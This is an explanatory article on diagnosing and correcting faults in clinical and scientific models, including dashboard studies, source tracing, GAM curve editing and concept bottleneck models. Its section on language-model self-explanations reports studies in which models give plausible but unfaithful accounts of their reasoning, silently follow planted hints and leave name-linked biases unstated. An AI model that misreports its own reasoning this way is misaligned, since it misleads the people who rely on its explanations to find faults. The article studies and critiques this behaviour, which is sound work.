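At that rate, a reviewer who draws 20 cases at random has about an even chance of seeing at least one affected case, and needs to draw about 90 for a 95% chance. The reviewer must also recognise the case as affected. Idahl and colleagues criticise many experiments for avoiding the difficulty of finding affected cases by showing people only cases that contain the fault.

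### What the EXMOS studies found

*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these views with health workers. The model, trained on the records of 768 women, predicted diabetes from eight features. The records had faults a nurse might notice, with many zeros where a measurement should be. Participants could remove features, exclude patients with values outside a chosen range, or accept automatic corrections, and then retrain the model.

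The first study had 70 participants, including nurses, paramedics and trainees. Each used one of three dashboards and had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy as far above the initial 80% as possible. The researchers recorded the final accuracy, participants' self-reported workload, their trust in the system and how well they understood it.

| Dashboard | What it showed | Participants | Share who raised accuracy | Share of manual attempts that raised accuracy |
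|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Distributions, unusual values, a data quality score | 25 | 59% | 64% |
| Model | Feature importance (SHAP), surrogate rules | 27 | 40% | 46% |
| Combined | All of these | 18 | 89% | 75% |

The success rates call for some caution. The paper's exact figure of 59.25% fits 16 people out of 27, and 40% fits 10 out of 25, so the paper probably has either the two group sizes or the two percentages swapped.

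The paper reports no standardised effect sizes, but they can be calculated from its test statistics. If each participant in the combined group is paired with each participant in the data group, the combined-group participant was more accurate in roughly 70% of pairs, counting ties as half (p = 0.004). Against the model group, the figure is roughly 77% (p = 0.001). The data group beat the model group in about 63% of pairs, which could be chance (p = 0.102). This is good evidence that both kinds of explanation together work better than either alone, but only weak evidence that explanations of the data work better than explanations of the model.

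Participants also found the combined dashboard more work to use. Trust and understanding did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers excluded 22 people who had not finished, and the combined group ended up the smallest, with 18. If its most overwhelmed members gave up, the results make that dashboard look better than it is. The study also had no group without explanations, and it measured overall accuracy, which can rise without anyone finding a particular fault.

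Interviews with 30 other health workers, in a second study, help explain the results. Sixteen said that explanations of the model alone were insufficient and gave them nothing to act on. A nurse learns nothing new from a chart that ranks glucose first. The bar for blood pressure looks much the same whether the readings are sound or some patients have a recorded pressure of zero, so she can't use it to work out what to correct. The distributions do show the zeros, and one participant inferred from the extreme values that the fault might lie in the system rather than in the patients. Another saw the accuracy rise and the explanations change after retraining, but could not tell why. A third wanted the importance chart to show "the steps to reduce risk of diabetes", which it cannot do.

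### Can people spot a defective model?

EXMOS participants knew their model needed improvement. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to decide whether a model was defective. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells software for recognising dog breeds. They saw photographs, the model's predictions, and heat maps showing which parts of each image had influenced the prediction, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The model was sound for some participants and had a planted fault for others.

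The median ratings with three kinds of heat map were 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model, and 1, 2 and 1 for a model trained on wrong labels. But participants rejected the second model because its predictions were visibly wrong, and they hardly used the heat maps. A third model, which had learned to recognise the background instead of the dog, was more revealing. Its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, with a wide spread. Most participants said the heat map highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some recommended the model anyway.

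Separate tests on pictures of birds and dogs confirmed that heat maps can pick out a misleading background. The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels in the training data, because the map for a picture looked similar whether its label was right or wrong.

Participants may have relied on the predictions because most people can tell when a model gets a dog's breed wrong. A doctor can't check a risk score this way, since the outcome may not be known for weeks. That might make doctors pay more attention to explanations, but it also leaves them less able to notice when an explanation is misleading.

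A follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), compared practitioners who had been warned about possible false signals with others who had not. It concluded that explanations can reveal a model's reliance on a visible false signal if the user already knows what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this for some methods, but it evaluates them by a computed score, which doesn't show that a person would notice the fault. For the pneumonia model, a doctor who already suspects a problem with how the model treats asthma can use an importance display to check it, but giving all the doctors a display in the hope that someone spots the problem is much less likely to work.

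### Tracing a language model's answer to its sources

If a hospital's language-model assistant tells a nurse that asthmatics with pneumonia can usually go home, the fix depends on where the advice came from. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a document library and passes the best-matching passages to the model along with the question. The hospital can log these passages and check whether an outdated guideline was among them.

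The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) distinguishes this from looking for sources after the model has written its answer. A source found afterwards may support the answer without having influenced it. A passage in the log may also have made no difference, which the hospital can test by removing it and asking the question again several times. If the bad advice disappears, the hospital has found a document to correct. If it persists, it may come from another passage, the assistant's written instructions or the model's training.

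Training text is much harder to search. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for searching the training text of OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. The tool finds stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training text, which contains 3.2 billion documents for the largest model. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. This takes only about 4.5 seconds per answer because the tool uses an index, built in advance, that lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the text starting there.

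A user can then open a document and might see that a claim matches text on an unreliable website. But Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document should not be read as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. The model might have given the same answer without that document, and the tool will miss a document that shaped the answer but used different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in program code broke OLMoTrace's longer matches into short, common fragments, and the true source no longer ranked first. The tool also needs the complete training data, which most commercial providers do not release.

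Other methods look for the training texts that influenced an answer rather than texts that share its words. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a model slightly towards and away from a given answer, then measure which training texts it now predicts better or worse. They report better results than earlier methods but still call the underlying question a fundamental open problem. *DebugLM* (2026) argues that tracing after the fact takes a lot of computation and becomes unstable when a model goes through several stages of training, as most now do. It instead teaches the model labels for its data sources during training, which only a provider can do.

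Most hospitals can trace retrieved documents but little else. If the fault seems to lie in the training data, the most useful thing a user can do is send the provider a reproducible example.

### Asking a language model to explain itself

Language models can explain their answers, and many write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. In *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, Herrera (2025) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. It is plausible if it convinces its audience, truthful if it fits the facts, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A user looking for a fault needs a faithful explanation, because one that is merely plausible may lead them to repair the wrong thing.

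Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought is not enough on its own. In one of their examples, researchers examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate with a separate calculation, but when asked for its method, it described the school method of carrying digits. The answer was right and the explanation plausible, so only someone with access to the model's internal components could have found the discrepancy.

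Other discrepancies show up in ordinary use. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. When a hint pointed to a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while the other models' explanations almost never did.

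They also had the models quote the part of the question behind each reasoning step, then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six models in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, and found that removing a cited clinical concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. For a newborn with a suspected genetic syndrome, GPT-4o-mini cited both facial abnormalities and a heart defect. Removing the heart defect changed its answer, but removing the facial abnormalities did not.

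These low percentages probably overstate the problem. If a patient has four signs of a disease, a good doctor will often reach the same diagnosis from any three, even though all four are real reasons. This redundancy may also explain why Bolla and colleagues found that removals changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones. However, some answers would have changed anyway, because these models do not always give the same answer twice, and this makes the problem look smaller.

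How well users can diagnose a fault also depends on which part of the output they see. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 openly available reasoning models on questions with planted hints. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A simpler keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The exact rates depend heavily on the counting method, but the gap between reasoning texts and final answers is large. Users who want to diagnose a fault should ask for the full reasoning text if the provider makes it available.

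Explanations may be least reliable on discrimination. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) varied details of applications for jobs, loans and university places, and looked for effects on the models' decisions that their reasoning did not mention. In hiring, it found such biases linked to Black-sounding names in five models. The effects were small, around 3 to 5%, so someone who read a few well-argued refusals would be unlikely to notice them.

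The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will treat similar cases. Their observers were other language models. Each saw a model's answer about one case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects. It did this once with the model's explanation and once without. The researchers scored the benefit as

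(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise observers' accuracy from 70% to 78%, they achieve 8 of the 30 possible percentage points, for a score of 27%. Scores across 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations were informative. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. But 5% to 15% of them led all five observers to the wrong prediction. Users can therefore use explanations to form hypotheses about a fault, but they need to test those hypotheses on other cases.

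### From a suspicion to a testable fault

"The model seems wrong about asthmatics" is too vague for a reviewer to check. The following steps turn it into something more definite.

1. Save the case. Keep the exact input, the output, the date and the version of the system, along with any retrieved documents. Write down what the output should have been and what the hospital uses it for.
2. Check the surroundings. Someone may have typed in the wrong age, or a threshold may have changed. In these cases the model itself may be fine.
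3. Change one thing and run the case again. Here the doctor removes asthma from the record and compares the scores. If the record also lists an inhaler, it is worth removing that too, because the model may have learned the pattern from either.
4. With a language model, repeat both versions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that deleting a comma can change a model's output, so one run proves little. Ten runs of each version, with some changes of wording, give a much better idea. The user can also ask what change to the case would reverse the answer, make that change and see whether the answer flips, a test that *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses to measure faithfulness.
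5. Choose further cases on purpose. A random sample will contain few asthmatics, so the doctor should take all of them from the past year, plus a comparison group with another chronic lung disease.
6. Predict before looking. The doctor writes down the expected result for each new case and what result would count against the suspicion. If the predictions fail, the first case may have been a fluke.
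7. Look for a cause in the training data or the retrieved documents. A cause makes the fault more credible and suggests where to intervene, but the fault is worth reporting without one.

With invented numbers, the result might read: "Version 3 of the model gives pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than it gives the same patients when asthma is removed from their records. The risk was lower for 188 of last year's 200 asthmatic patients, and the median difference was 4 points. In 31 cases, the difference put the patient below the 10% threshold for admission. We use the score to decide who can go home, and asthma is not a reason to send a patient home. In the training data, asthmatics usually received intensive care. If the same test on the previous year's patients shows no difference, we are wrong."

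## Correcting a model through its training data or its parameters

The doctor can now point to a fault in the pneumonia model, and a reviewer can check it. One way to correct the fault is data-centric steering, which means altering the training data and retraining the model. Another is to change the model's parameters by hand. Retraining works for almost any kind of model, whereas editing by hand is far more predictable but requires a model with a simple structure. The 2015 pneumonia model is simple enough, and a physician has since helped researchers edit it.

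### Changing the training data

A nurse who thinks that bad records are harming the diabetes model from the EXMOS studies could steer the model in five steps.

1. Exclude a variable. If clinics measure skinfold thickness carelessly, the nurse can remove it, and the new model will have to do without it.
2. Limit a variable's range. No living patient has a blood pressure of zero, so the nurse sets a lower limit of 40, and the system drops every patient below it.
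3. Remove bad records, such as a patient who appears twice with different outcomes.
4. Retrain. The program fits a new model to the remaining records, and any of its parameters may change.
5. Compare the old and new models on the same patients, none of whom either model saw in training.

A range limit on one variable can discard valid data for others. If half the patients have no insulin reading and the database stores this as zero, a lower limit on insulin removes those patients' records, including their glucose and age values.

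The nurse should also compare the two models patient by patient. Suppose the old model is right about 156 of 200 test patients and the new one about 162. The new model might have corrected 14 of the old one's errors and made 8 new ones, and the nurse should find out which patients those 8 are. The test should include patients with odd readings, because the clinic will continue to see them. If the nurse removes these difficult patients from the test as well, measured accuracy will rise even if the model is no better.

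### An experiment with 74 health workers

*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* tested how well health workers could correct a model through its training data, using the same diabetes records as EXMOS. The researchers recruited 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees online and randomly assigned 37 to manual steering and 37 to automated steering. The manual group could exclude variables and set upper and lower limits. The automated group could not edit the data directly, but the system found possible problems, showed the data before and after each correction, and let participants choose which corrections to accept. Both groups saw a dashboard of explanations and had ten minutes to make the model as accurate as possible, retraining it as often as they liked.

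In the manual group, 84% of participants raised the model's accuracy, against 67% in the automated group. That gap is about six people and could be due to chance. The final accuracy scores are stronger evidence of a difference. In the same kind of pairwise comparison as for EXMOS, the manual participant had the more accurate model in roughly 77% of pairs (p < 0.001). Manual steering was also more effective, measured as the share of attempted configurations that raised accuracy (0.71, against 0.51 for automated steering, p = 0.005). It took more clicks, but not significantly more retraining attempts.

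Trust did not change significantly in either group, and the changes did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.90), though a study of this size could miss a small effect of control on trust. The manual group scored significantly higher on a test of understanding after the task than before it, while the automated group's improvement was not significant. But the two improvements did not differ significantly, so the study is poor evidence that people learn more from hands-on control.

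The result also depends on the quality of the automatic corrections, and a better algorithm might have beaten the health workers. Ten minutes is very little time, the dataset is small and covers only women, and 60 of the 74 participants were under 30. Anyone who retrains repeatedly while watching the score will gain a little by luck, though this can't easily explain the difference between two groups that retrained about equally often.

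The most serious limit for governance is that the goal was accuracy. In the pneumonia case, a model that stops treating asthma as protective may well predict the old records less accurately, so a participant rewarded for accuracy would have had every reason to leave the fault uncorrected.

Some participants in the manual group were uneasy about their power to change the model. One warned that "incorrect changes can be too risky" with medical data, and others became sceptical when their changes made the model worse. The researchers suggest that colleagues approve each other's changes, and that future systems combine manual control with automated help.

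### Repairing the asthma fault by retraining

Caruana and colleagues list three ways to retrain the neural networks of the 1990s so that they no longer treat asthma as protective, but each has a drawback.

Developers could relabel the asthmatics in the training data as having died, to reflect the intensive care they needed. But needing intensive care is not the same as dying, so the new model would greatly exaggerate the danger of asthma. They could drop all asthmatics from the data, but then the model would be trained on none of the patients the doctor is worried about. Or they could delete the asthma variable, but this may not remove the effect, because the pneumonia records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which a model can use as stand-ins for asthma.

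Suppose a linear score gives asthma a weight of −0.2 and wheezing a weight of +0.1, and 60% of wheezing patients have asthma, compared with 10% of the others. A developer then deletes the asthma variable and retrains the model. Because wheezing patients are 50 percentage points more likely to have asthma, retraining adds half of asthma's −0.2 to the weight for wheezing, which falls from +0.1 to zero. Wheezing is a warning sign, but it no longer affects the score, even for patients who have never had asthma.

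In a simulation in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) found that refitting a model without a variable changed nothing, because a correlated variable carried the effect. Deleting a misleading variable can also make a model rely more on another misleading one. In a worked example in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020), deleting one misleading variable raises the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. The model's estimate of a genuine variable's effect then moves from −2 to −3, although the true effect is +2, so predictions get even worse for groups that vary a lot on this variable.

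In the 2022 talk, Caruana therefore recommended keeping the suspect variable during training, letting the model become as biased as it can, and then deleting or editing what it has learned. In the linear example, training with asthma keeps the coefficient for wheezing at +0.1, and the developer can then set the coefficient for asthma to zero. This works only if the developer can find the effect inside the model and change it there.

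### Generalised additive models

A generalised additive model, or GAM, makes this possible. It gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results:

g(y) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fk(xk)

Here x1 to xk are the facts about a patient, such as age and heart rate. The intercept, b0, is a starting score that everyone receives. Each f is a shape function, a curve that turns one fact into points for or against the outcome. The left-hand side is the predicted outcome y on a scale set by g, the link function. When the model predicts a probability, g usually converts it into log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. To turn a total score s back into a probability p, the model calculates

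p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If an edit raises a patient's score from −2.0 to −1.5, the patient's risk rises from 11.9% to 18.2%. The same half-point increase raises the risk from 50% to 62.2% for a patient who starts at 0, but only from 1.8% to 2.9% for one who starts at −4. An editor who moves a curve therefore also needs to check the resulting probabilities, because a change that barely affects the risk for healthy patients may greatly affect it for sick ones.

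*Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues, 2025) compares each curve to a lookup table. The program finds the row for the patient's age, reads off a score, does the same for every other variable, and adds the scores to the intercept. A user edits the model by changing the score in a row. If someone adds 0.2 to the score for asthma, every asthmatic's total rises by 0.2, whatever their age or heart rate, and nobody else's total changes.

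The curves can still take complicated shapes. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes how the explainable boosting machine, a modern type of GAM, learns them. The program fits a tiny decision tree to the model's remaining errors using a single variable, adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the model, and moves on to the next variable. It may cycle through all the variables thousands of times. Because each tree uses only one variable, the program can then add up all the trees for age into a single curve.

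Many of these models also include terms for pairs of variables, so that cancer, for example, can matter more at some ages than at others. The 2015 pneumonia model has 46 single-variable terms and 10 pairs, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs. An editor who changes the age curve also has to check the pairs that include age, because they may contain the same fault.

The simpler model was no less accurate on the pneumonia data. Caruana and colleagues scored their models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived. Their additive model with pairs scored 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read.

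### Editing the pneumonia model

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for editing these curves in a web browser. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, level it with a neighbouring part, force it to rise or fall steadily, or set it to zero. The program immediately recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected part, or for a subgroup such as women. It also shows how the affected patients differ from the rest and keeps a history of edits.

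The team used it to correct three patterns in the pneumonia model. A machine learning researcher made the edits after discussing each one with a physician and two other researchers.

The team began with age, the most important variable. The model's risk score rose with age until 100, then dropped sharply to about the level of patients 30 years younger. A handful of unusual cases may have caused the drop, since few patients were that old, or people who live past 100 may be unusually tough. The physicians did not want to deny care to very old patients without good evidence for the second explanation, so the team gave everyone over 100 the same score as slightly younger patients.

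GAM Changer then showed that accuracy had fallen by 0.0004, or two patients in a sample of 5,000. The edit affected 28 patients in the sample, and the model now wrongly predicted that two of them would die. Women were over-represented among the 28, since they tend to live longer.

The tiny fall in accuracy does not prove that the edit is safe, because overall accuracy would have fallen by no more than 0.0056 even if the model had got all 28 patients wrong. The figure for those 28 is more informative, but they came from the training data and are too few to show whether the edit helps. The case for the edit rests mainly on the physicians' judgement that a needless admission does less harm than a missed one.

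The second pattern was a sudden 4.89% rise in the predicted probability of death between the ages of 86 and 87. Patients aged 81 to 86 might have missed care because of it, so the team replaced the curve between 81 and 87 with a straight line. In a made-up example where the score is 0.20 at every age from 81 to 86 and 0.44 at 87, the line rises by 0.04 a year, so an 86-year-old's score goes from 0.20 to 0.40.

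Finally, they set the asthma effect to zero. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the tool, reports that this raised the score for having asthma from −0.2 to 0. For an asthmatic patient whose total score was −2.2, the edit raises the predicted risk from just under 10% to 11.9%. A hospital that admits patients above 10% would now admit this patient.

Zero is a cautious score for asthma but probably still too low, because asthmatics with pneumonia are at much higher risk if they do not go to hospital, according to Caruana and colleagues. The hospital records cannot be used to estimate how much higher, so a doctor who wants a positive score has to get it from another source, such as medical studies or the judgement of specialists. Setting only the asthma bar to zero also gives asthmatics a very slightly lower risk score than otherwise identical patients, because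 GAM Changer centres each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. If one patient in ten has asthma and asthma scores −0.2, for example, everyone else scores about +0.02. Deleting the whole term avoids this.

The team also trained two less readable models on the same data, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds a long series of decision trees. Both had the same drop after age 100, but it was harder to see.

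### Choosing between two edits

A physician on the same team made the edits to a second model, which predicted whether a child in hospital should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was trained on data from 26,564 children, and one of its variables was the child's breathing rate compared with the normal rate for their age. The risk score should have risen steadily as breathing got faster than normal, but it went up and down.

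The physician could remove the wobbles in two ways. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between the ends of the selected range. Isotonic regression finds the curve that never falls and differs least from the original, by averaging neighbouring scores wherever the original falls. Suppose four neighbouring ranges contain equal numbers of children and have scores of 0.30, 0.40, 0.34 and 0.50. Interpolation gives 0.30, 0.37, 0.43 and 0.50. Isotonic regression averages the middle two scores and gives 0.30, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.50, which leaves a flat stretch in the middle.

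The physician chose isotonic regression because the real curve had a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths a minute above normal. Children with asthma or bronchiolitis, a common chest infection, often breathe this fast and are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. A straight line would have removed that information. Someone with no medical training might have preferred the line because it looks tidier.

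The model gave children with extremely low blood pressure readings a lower risk score than those with moderately low ones. The lowest readings were probably measurement errors, and only 19 children in a sample of 5,000 had them. The physician still raised the score of every child below a certain reading to match those just above it. The physician accepted more false alarms, and so more needless examinations of healthy children, because the old score could have delayed treatment for a dying child whose reading was correct.

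This is a judgement about which mistake is worse, and it cannot be derived from the data. Wang and colleagues point out that for prostate cancer screening, where false positives are much riskier, they might instead prioritise lowering the predicted risk. Reviewers of an edit should therefore ask which mistake the editor was trying to avoid, and whether the people affected would agree. In 2022 the team planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor its performance.

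### Finding out why a curve has its shape

Users can easily redraw a strange curve without understanding it. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, went back to the pneumonia data and found that many oddities were effects of treatment. Doctors often begin a treatment when a test result passes a round number, so patients just past that number do better than those just short of it.

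In recent intensive care records from one American hospital system, the risk of death was highest for patients with moderately raised creatinine, a substance in the blood that rises when the kidneys fail, and fell sharply for those with the highest levels. Use of continuous dialysis jumped at two creatinine levels, so the sickest patients probably did better because they received more treatment. A doctor editing this curve could remove the misleadingly low risk by raising the far end to the level of the peak, but smoothing the curve with a line from the peak down to the far end would preserve it. The drop may also be a reason to consider treating moderately ill patients earlier, and nobody will notice that if someone smooths the drop away without telling anyone.

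According to Lengerich and colleagues, a valley in a risk curve usually marks the healthy range, since both very low and very high readings are dangerous. A peak followed by a fall often suggests a hidden treatment. Sparse data can also produce jumps, so they retrain the model on many random samples of the patients to see which features of the curve persist.

They also found that the pneumonia model has the same kind of problem with other conditions. It lowered the predicted odds of death by 20% for asthma, 18% for chronic lung disease, and more than 30% for a history of chest pain. A hospital that corrects only the asthma effect may still send home patients with a history of chest pain.

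A curve may also have no single correct shape. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) shows that when variables are correlated, models with different curves can predict almost equally well. Suppose every asthmatic in the records uses an inhaler and nobody else does. The data then fix only the sum of the two scores, say −0.2. One model might give −0.1 to each, while another might give +0.3 to asthma and −0.5 to inhalers. If the doctor sets asthma to zero, the asthmatics' total rises to −0.1 in the first model, which leaves half the error. In the second it falls to −0.5, so the edit makes the fault worse even though the screen shows that asthma no longer has any effect.

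Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several good models instead of one. The doctor can also check the result directly by rescoring last year's 200 asthmatics after the edit, with both asthma and inhalers removed from their records for comparison.

### When a sensible edit lowers accuracy

Recent examples outside medicine show that edits can have much greater drawbacks than they did in the pneumonia model. Hsiao and colleagues edited a model of lateral spreading, in which wet ground slides sideways during an earthquake. They had trained it on records from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The model had learned that very shallow groundwater makes spreading less likely, although waterlogged soil is more prone to it. Only 21 training sites had such shallow groundwater, and the ground had spread at two of them.

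The team fitted smooth curves to the parts of the model's groundwater and shaking curves that they trusted, and used a simple step function for distance from the nearest river. They also had to correct the tables for pairs of inputs. The table for groundwater and shaking, for instance, subtracted points where the water was shallow and the shaking strong. They replaced only the cells that disagreed badly with the corrected curves, about 12% of the table, to keep most of what the model had learned.

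Accuracy on the test sites fell from 80% to 75%. The edit corrected the model's predictions at 56 sites and introduced errors at 109. Most of the new errors were false alarms, which rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of all test sites, while missed cases barely changed. At one site, which was close to a river and shaken hard, the ground had not shifted. The original model predicted this correctly because it treated strong shaking near a river as a sign of safety. The edited model's prediction was consistent with physics, but it wrongly indicated that the ground had shifted.

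Hsiao and colleagues consider the trade acceptable. They suspect that something missing from the data, such as soil type, protected these sites, and that the original model had learned a false substitute for it. This is plausible, and a model with sound physics may do better in the next earthquake. But all their test sites came from the same earthquake, so the study shows the drawback of the edits but not whether they improve predictions for other earthquakes. The case for the asthma edit is stronger, because doctors know what treatment made the old records misleading.

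Mitchell and colleagues edited a model to adapt it to a slightly different task. They wanted to find overshooting tops, the domes that push through the top of a severe thunderstorm, but had labels only for convection, the rising air that produces storms in general. They trained the model on convection and then edited two of its curves. One had a spike at low brightness, which they traced to small, low clouds and other dark areas and then flattened. In the other, which represented cloud texture, they increased the weight on very rough cloud.

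The edited model found 14.4% of the labelled convection, up from 7.0%, while the share of its detections that matched a label fell from 51.9% to 48.7%. These figures are a poor measure of success, because a perfect detector of overshooting tops would not flag most convection. The team also looked at individual storms and did not claim that the model was ready for use.

Too much fine-tuning made their model worse, so they advise against making a major change because of a single case. They recommend editing with the training data in view and checking unseen data only after a round of changes, because an editor who looks at the test results after every change will start fitting the model to the test data. Editing could not fix some faults. The model confused overshooting tops with other cold, rough clouds, and no change to its curves could separate them, because none of its three variables distinguished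 them.

Salvadé and Hillel (2026) offer a compromise between editing and retraining in *ParamBoost*. Their program lets experts set rules before training, such as that risk must never fall as age rises, and then finds the curves that best fit the data within those rules. They report only a modest loss of accuracy when they apply these rules selectively. Training can adjust the other curves to the rule, which may give a better fit than a later edit, but correlated variables could then reproduce the effect that the rule forbids.

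### Which route to take

| | Changing the data and retraining | Editing a curve |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable models | Almost any, including neural networks | Additive models and a few other simple types |
| Suitable faults | Wrong, missing or unrepresentative records | Patterns that are real in the records but wrong for the model's purpose |
| Patients affected | Possibly all of them | Those in the edited part of the curve, whom the program can list |
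| What the user needs | The training data and a way to retrain | Access to the parameters and a reason for the new score |
| Main danger | A correlated variable takes over the effect | The user's belief is wrong, or another curve contains part of the effect |
| After the next retraining | The correction lasts if the new data include it | The old pattern may return unless someone repeats the edit |

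For the asthma fault, editing the model is the better choice because the records are accurate and the analyst can list every patient whose score will change. In the hospital's three tiers, such an edit is closer to a new threshold than to a retrained model. If the fault came from blood pressures recorded as zero, correcting the records would make more sense, because the zeros may have distorted many curves.

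*Perspectives on incorporating expert feedback into model updates*, a review of the field, describes direct editing as an option for simple, transparent models. It is rarely an option for neural networks, because most of their parameters control the effects of several variables together. For example, a network might have a unit that adds 1 for each of asthma, wheezing and fever, subtracts 1 from the total, and outputs the result if it is above zero. The network then subtracts 0.2 times this output from the risk score. Asthma alone has no effect, asthma with fever lowers the score by 0.2, and all three together lower it by 0.4. If the doctor changes the 0.2 to zero, the asthma effect disappears, but so does the effect of wheezing with fever in patients who have never had asthma. A real network may have thousands of such units, each combining variables in a different way.

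The hospital could still make a cruder repair by setting the network's asthma input to "no" for every patient. Each asthmatic would then get the same score as an otherwise identical patient without asthma. This removes the direct effect of asthma on the score, but not anything the network has learned from wheezing or inhaler use. It also can't raise the predicted risk for asthmatics above average, and it doesn't reveal the similar fault with chest pain.

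## Changing a model through its internal concepts

Researchers have tried two ways to make neural networks easier to edit. One is to build a network that has to use named concepts as an intermediate step towards its answer. The other is to search a trained network's activations for components that correspond to concepts. Both let a user correct a single answer fairly easily by changing a concept or component, but it is much harder to know how the same change would affect all the other answers.

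### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two steps. The first part of the network turns the input into scores for concepts that people have chosen and named. The second part predicts the outcome from those scores alone:

c = g(x), then y = f(c)

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents a model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. The model first scores ten signs that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then uses those scores to predict severity on a scale from 0 to 3.

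Take a simplified version with two concepts, in which

severity = 0.2 + 1.5 × narrowing + 1.0 × bone spur

For one X-ray, the network gives narrowing a score of 0.2 and bone spur a score of 0.9, so the predicted severity is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.4. A radiologist sees that the "spur" is only a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, which lowers the prediction to 0.5.

The knee model was at least as accurate as an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.42 grades against 0.44. When the researchers replaced two of the ten concept scores with the correct values, the error fell to about 0.3. They simulated these corrections by copying readings from the dataset, without a radiologist taking part, so the result assumes a user who always notices a wrong score and never makes a mistake.

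How well corrections work also depends on how the model was trained. If developers train the second part on true concept values, it responds well to corrections but is slightly less accurate without them. If they train the whole network together and give the concepts too little weight, the scores can stop measuring the concepts they are named after. In one such model, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. A hospital buying a concept bottleneck model should therefore ask whether the provider has tested if corrections improve its predictions, as well as how accurate it is without them.

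Somebody also has to label the training images with concepts, which *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes as a substantial burden. The labels can partly offset this work by reducing the amount of data needed. The knee model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the data. Some developers let information bypass the concept layer so that they don't need a complete list of concepts. But then a radiologist who sets "bone spur" to 0 cannot be sure that the network has stopped using the spur, because the network may still detect it through the bypass.

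### Correcting one case or changing the model

The radiologist's correction applies to one X-ray. If the next image has the same flaw, the model will make the same mistake.

She could try to change the model for everyone by halving the weight on bone spurs. The X-ray with the flaw would then get a severity of 0.95 instead of 1.4, but so would an X-ray with a real spur and the same scores. The fault is in the first part of the network, which mistakes image flaws for spurs, and she can't edit that part in an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

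Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, point out that users cannot check what a model's learned concept means. For example, a concept named "has stripes" may depend on the image's background. In their design, the network compares parts of each image with a set of stored example pictures, called prototypes, and takes its concepts from the closest match. Users can browse a table of the prototypes and their concepts, then relabel a prototype, delete it or add a new one. Each edit changes the model for all later images.

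In a test of this method on pictures of handwritten digits, deliberate errors in the training labels led the model to learn some bad prototypes, such as a picture of a 1 that it counted as a 5. Deleting the bad prototypes raised the accuracy of the concepts from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. However, mislabelled digits are easy to spot, and medical images are rarely so clear. A larger set of prototypes makes the model more accurate but gives the user more to check.

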